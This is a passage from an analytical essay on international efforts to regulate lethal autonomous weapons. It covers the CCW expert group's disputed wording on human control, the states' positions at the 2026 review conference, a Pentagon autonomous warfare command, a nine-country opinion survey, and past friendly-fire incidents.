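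The group had argued about that phrase for years. Earlier drafts used "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a disarmament newsletter from Reaching Critical Will, the chair asked in 2025 whether people could exercise this judgement and control indirectly, for instance before the weapon selects a target. According to *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, his December 2025 draft moved the phrase from the part about existing law to the part about obligations specific to autonomous weapons. This made it look more like a new duty.

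By September the wording had become "control and human judgment". Greece told the meeting it preferred the original but could accept the change, because the text made clear that humans exercise the control (United Nations transcript).

Turkey then said for the record that the phrase adds nothing to existing law and does not require constant direct control of a weapon. It also interpreted the report as allowing a weapon to act by itself within limits that a person has authorised beforehand (United Nations transcript). Russia told the later meeting that states should choose the forms and methods of control for themselves.

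If those interpretations are right, an officer who launches a munition and cannot call it back may already satisfy the requirement. Turkey's statement does not bind other states, and those that want a treaty are unlikely to agree with it. But the group adopted the report by consensus, so the wording had to be vague enough for every member to accept.

Some of the prohibitions also rule out less than they seem to. An earlier draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), would have had states refrain from making or acquiring autonomous weapons that "cannot be used in compliance" with the laws of war. Almost any weapon can be used lawfully somewhere, such as in an empty desert, so this would rule out few of them. A ban on using autonomous weapons where their effects are hard to limit would matter more in practice.

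The restriction to military objectives by nature was also in that draft but had been removed by the time the ICRC commented in August. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes to the text at the last minute, and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) concludes that the report understates the group's progress but is a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

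### Two more years of talks

The report went to a review conference in November, where the convention's 128 parties had to decide what to do next. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), a tally by campaigners, lists 76 states that supported negotiations based on the experts' text, 70 of them parties to the convention. It also lists 130 states that favour a legally binding agreement in general. But the convention works by consensus, so a single party can block negotiations that most parties support.

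Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that governments agreed to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons. Negotiators announced the deal on 21 November, and a group of experts will report back in 2028. The decision does not mention a binding agreement, so the result could be a treaty or guidelines that governments are free to ignore.

Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and blocked formal negotiations all week. The other countries continued informally to get around its veto. Russia had argued in September that the laws of war already apply in full and that nobody had given a convincing reason for further restrictions. It also thinks autonomous weapons have big advantages that could reduce the harm done in war.

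The United States also considers existing law sufficient, and proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two European Union diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel resisted binding rules. France suggested a document with both binding and non-binding parts. Germany suggested an "international instrument", a term that does not specify whether it would be legally binding.

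Austria, which wanted a treaty, had warned in September that without one, each government would interpret the law in its own way. It also thought another round of discussion would not resolve the remaining disagreements. In the final hours, Austria, Ireland, Brazil and Belgium softened their positions because, according to a Brazilian diplomat, they feared leaving with nothing.

Campaigners want a treaty because they think voluntary rules will not protect civilians. Shortly before the conference, Human Rights Watch warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that inaction would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". Stop Killer Robots argues in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that nobody can be properly accountable for a weapon without meaningful human control, which includes understanding how the weapon works. The ICRC, which had asked for binding rules within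 a year, said it regretted the outcome.

Russia and the United States are right that existing law covers a good deal. An attacker who fails to verify a target breaks an old rule, and could ignore a new treaty in the same way. But Austria rightly answers that governments that agree existing law is enough may still disagree about what it requires of them. Turkey, which like the United States and Israel is not a party to Additional Protocol I, said in September that accepting the report's references to legal duties did not mean accepting that those duties bind every country.

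### Promises outside a treaty

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping also discussed AI that month, in Shenzhen. According to Voice of America, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks included this. Catherine Thorbecke reported that, in China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

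These commitments are weaker than the Geneva text. The person pressing the button in Article 36's example is "involved" in the decision, and so was the Israeli officer who said he spent 20 seconds on each target. Neither government explained which decisions it meant or how the other could check compliance. The statements might still be a useful starting point for talks about a specific danger, such as drone swarms that could fight each other before leaders know.

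The Pentagon is planning an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring its scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. A memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for it to begin operating, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo, the defence secretary could delegate his existing powers if Congress did not pass legislation.

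The command's approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". Many of these may be drones that people fly or unarmed vehicles, so the plan does not mean the United States has decided to remove people from attacks. Directive 3000.09 would apply to the new command. But if the command develops many autonomous weapons at once, the same few officials will have to review all of them, and commanders in a hurry may ask for waivers. If the Pentagon published the number of reviews and waivers each year, those figures would be good evidence of how seriously it takes its own rule.

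Companies can also set rules through their contracts. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) mentions the Pentagon's public dispute with Anthropic in 2026 over restrictions the company wanted on military uses of its models. One of the issues was fully autonomous weapons. A supplier has some power that diplomats lack, because it can refuse to sell or maintain a product, and it doesn't need 128 countries to agree.

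However the dispute ends, a contract restricts only one supplier's models. An armed force that dislikes the terms can look for a competitor with looser ones, or adapt a model whose weights anyone can download. The company may also be unable to see how the military uses its software on secret networks. Like the directive, a restriction on fully autonomous weapons still permits software to propose targets as long as a person approves them. That was why Amodei could say the school strike in Minab had not crossed Anthropic's red lines.

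### What the public thinks

Campaigners often argue that autonomous weapons offend the public conscience. This argument is legal as well as moral because, under the Martens clause, which Additional Protocol I repeats, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" protect people in cases that treaties do not cover. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause can make a weapon unlawful by itself or can only help interpret other rules.

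Jungherr and colleagues measured public opinion in January 2026. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, on a scale from 1 to 7. Three did not involve killing:

- finding enemy supply routes in satellite images;
- recommending safe evacuation routes;
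- controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications.

The other three did:

- identifying potential targets for air strikes;
- suggesting ways to attack during combat;
- a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

In every country, people were less favourable to the lethal uses than to the others, and the system without human intervention was the least popular of the six. But its average score was below the middle of the scale only in Britain, where it was 3.89. (The paper gives the middle as 3.5, but on a scale from 1 to 7 it is 4.) An average near the middle could mean that most people were lukewarm, or that many strongly approved and many strongly objected.

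Jungherr and colleagues also asked whether people objected in principle to machines making decisions about life and death. The table shows how strongly two attitudes went with support for military AI. A figure of 0.5 would mean that people one standard deviation higher on the attitude were half a standard deviation more supportive, after allowing for their other views:

| Attitude | All six uses together | Lethal system without human intervention |
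|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI benefits society | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Objection in principle to lethal autonomy | −0.02 | −0.17 |

Objecting to "killer robots" made people less willing to accept a weapon that kills by itself, but not noticeably more hostile to military AI as a whole. General enthusiasm for AI mattered much more in both cases. Contrary to what the researchers expected, people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of military uses, perhaps because they thought rival countries would use it anyway. Nationality accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in support.

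The results probably understate opposition to some autonomous weapons, because the question described a defence system and people might be less favourable to a drone that hunts soldiers through a village. The survey took place before the war in Iran. It did not include Russia, Israel, Ukraine or any country in Africa or Latin America, so it does not represent world opinion.

The survey evidence counts against both the claim that the public already condemns every autonomous weapon and the claim that people don't care whether a human makes the decision. But a survey can't establish whether a weapon is lawful or right, since a majority can approve of something cruel. The word "conscience" also suggests a considered moral judgement, which is more than a rating of how appropriate something seems.

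The higher scores for software that only proposes targets are the hardest to interpret. Respondents presumably imagined a person checking each proposal carefully. Nobody told them whether that person would have ten minutes or twenty seconds, or whether a commander was waiting for the next name. A better survey would vary those details to find out whether people support human approval as armed forces practise it.

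### Whether a rule would have changed the decision

The crew of the USS Gettysburg shot down a friendly jet almost two years after the 2023 version of the American directive took effect, so the case is a fairly direct test of it. The directive requires the armed forces to certify that operators have been trained to exercise judgement, and to review whether they understand what a system can and cannot do in realistic conditions. Navy investigators still blamed too little training with the rest of the carrier group. The requirement for judgement could not prevent the attack, because people made the decision and got it wrong.

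The Patriot crew destroyed the Tornado in 2003, nine years before the first version of the directive. As a supervised defence against missiles, the Patriot would probably have been exempt from the senior review anyway. Realistic testing might have revealed that the system's criteria for recognising missiles were too broad, and so prevented the false alarm. But once the alarm appeared, the directive would not have given the crew more than their one minute or shown them the wider air picture.

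A clear rule does not always help either. The Iranian operator who shot down flight 752 needed permission to fire, could not reach the coordination centre, and fired anyway. By contrast, the Army's Weapon Safe setting prevents a Patriot system from firing until its crew consents. It works under time pressure because operators do not have to remember a rule or find the courage to follow it.

None of the three texts would have made a difference to the Israeli officers who approved Lavender's names, because none covers that software. A useful rule would have to specify what a reviewer must see before approving a person as a target, such as when the army last confirmed who was using the phone. It would also have to require a record of whether the reviewer opened the file, so that an investigator could check later. An army under pressure could still break the rule, but it would be harder to do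 so just by giving reviewers less time.

The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would have the largest effect on the weapons themselves, because armies would not have them and no soldier could make a hurried mistake in supervising one. For the weapons that remain, the Geneva experts could write limits that engineers can build in, such as a maximum time that a munition may search before someone confirms that the area is still clear of civilians. The experts have until 2028, and Russia has already said that each state should decide such details.
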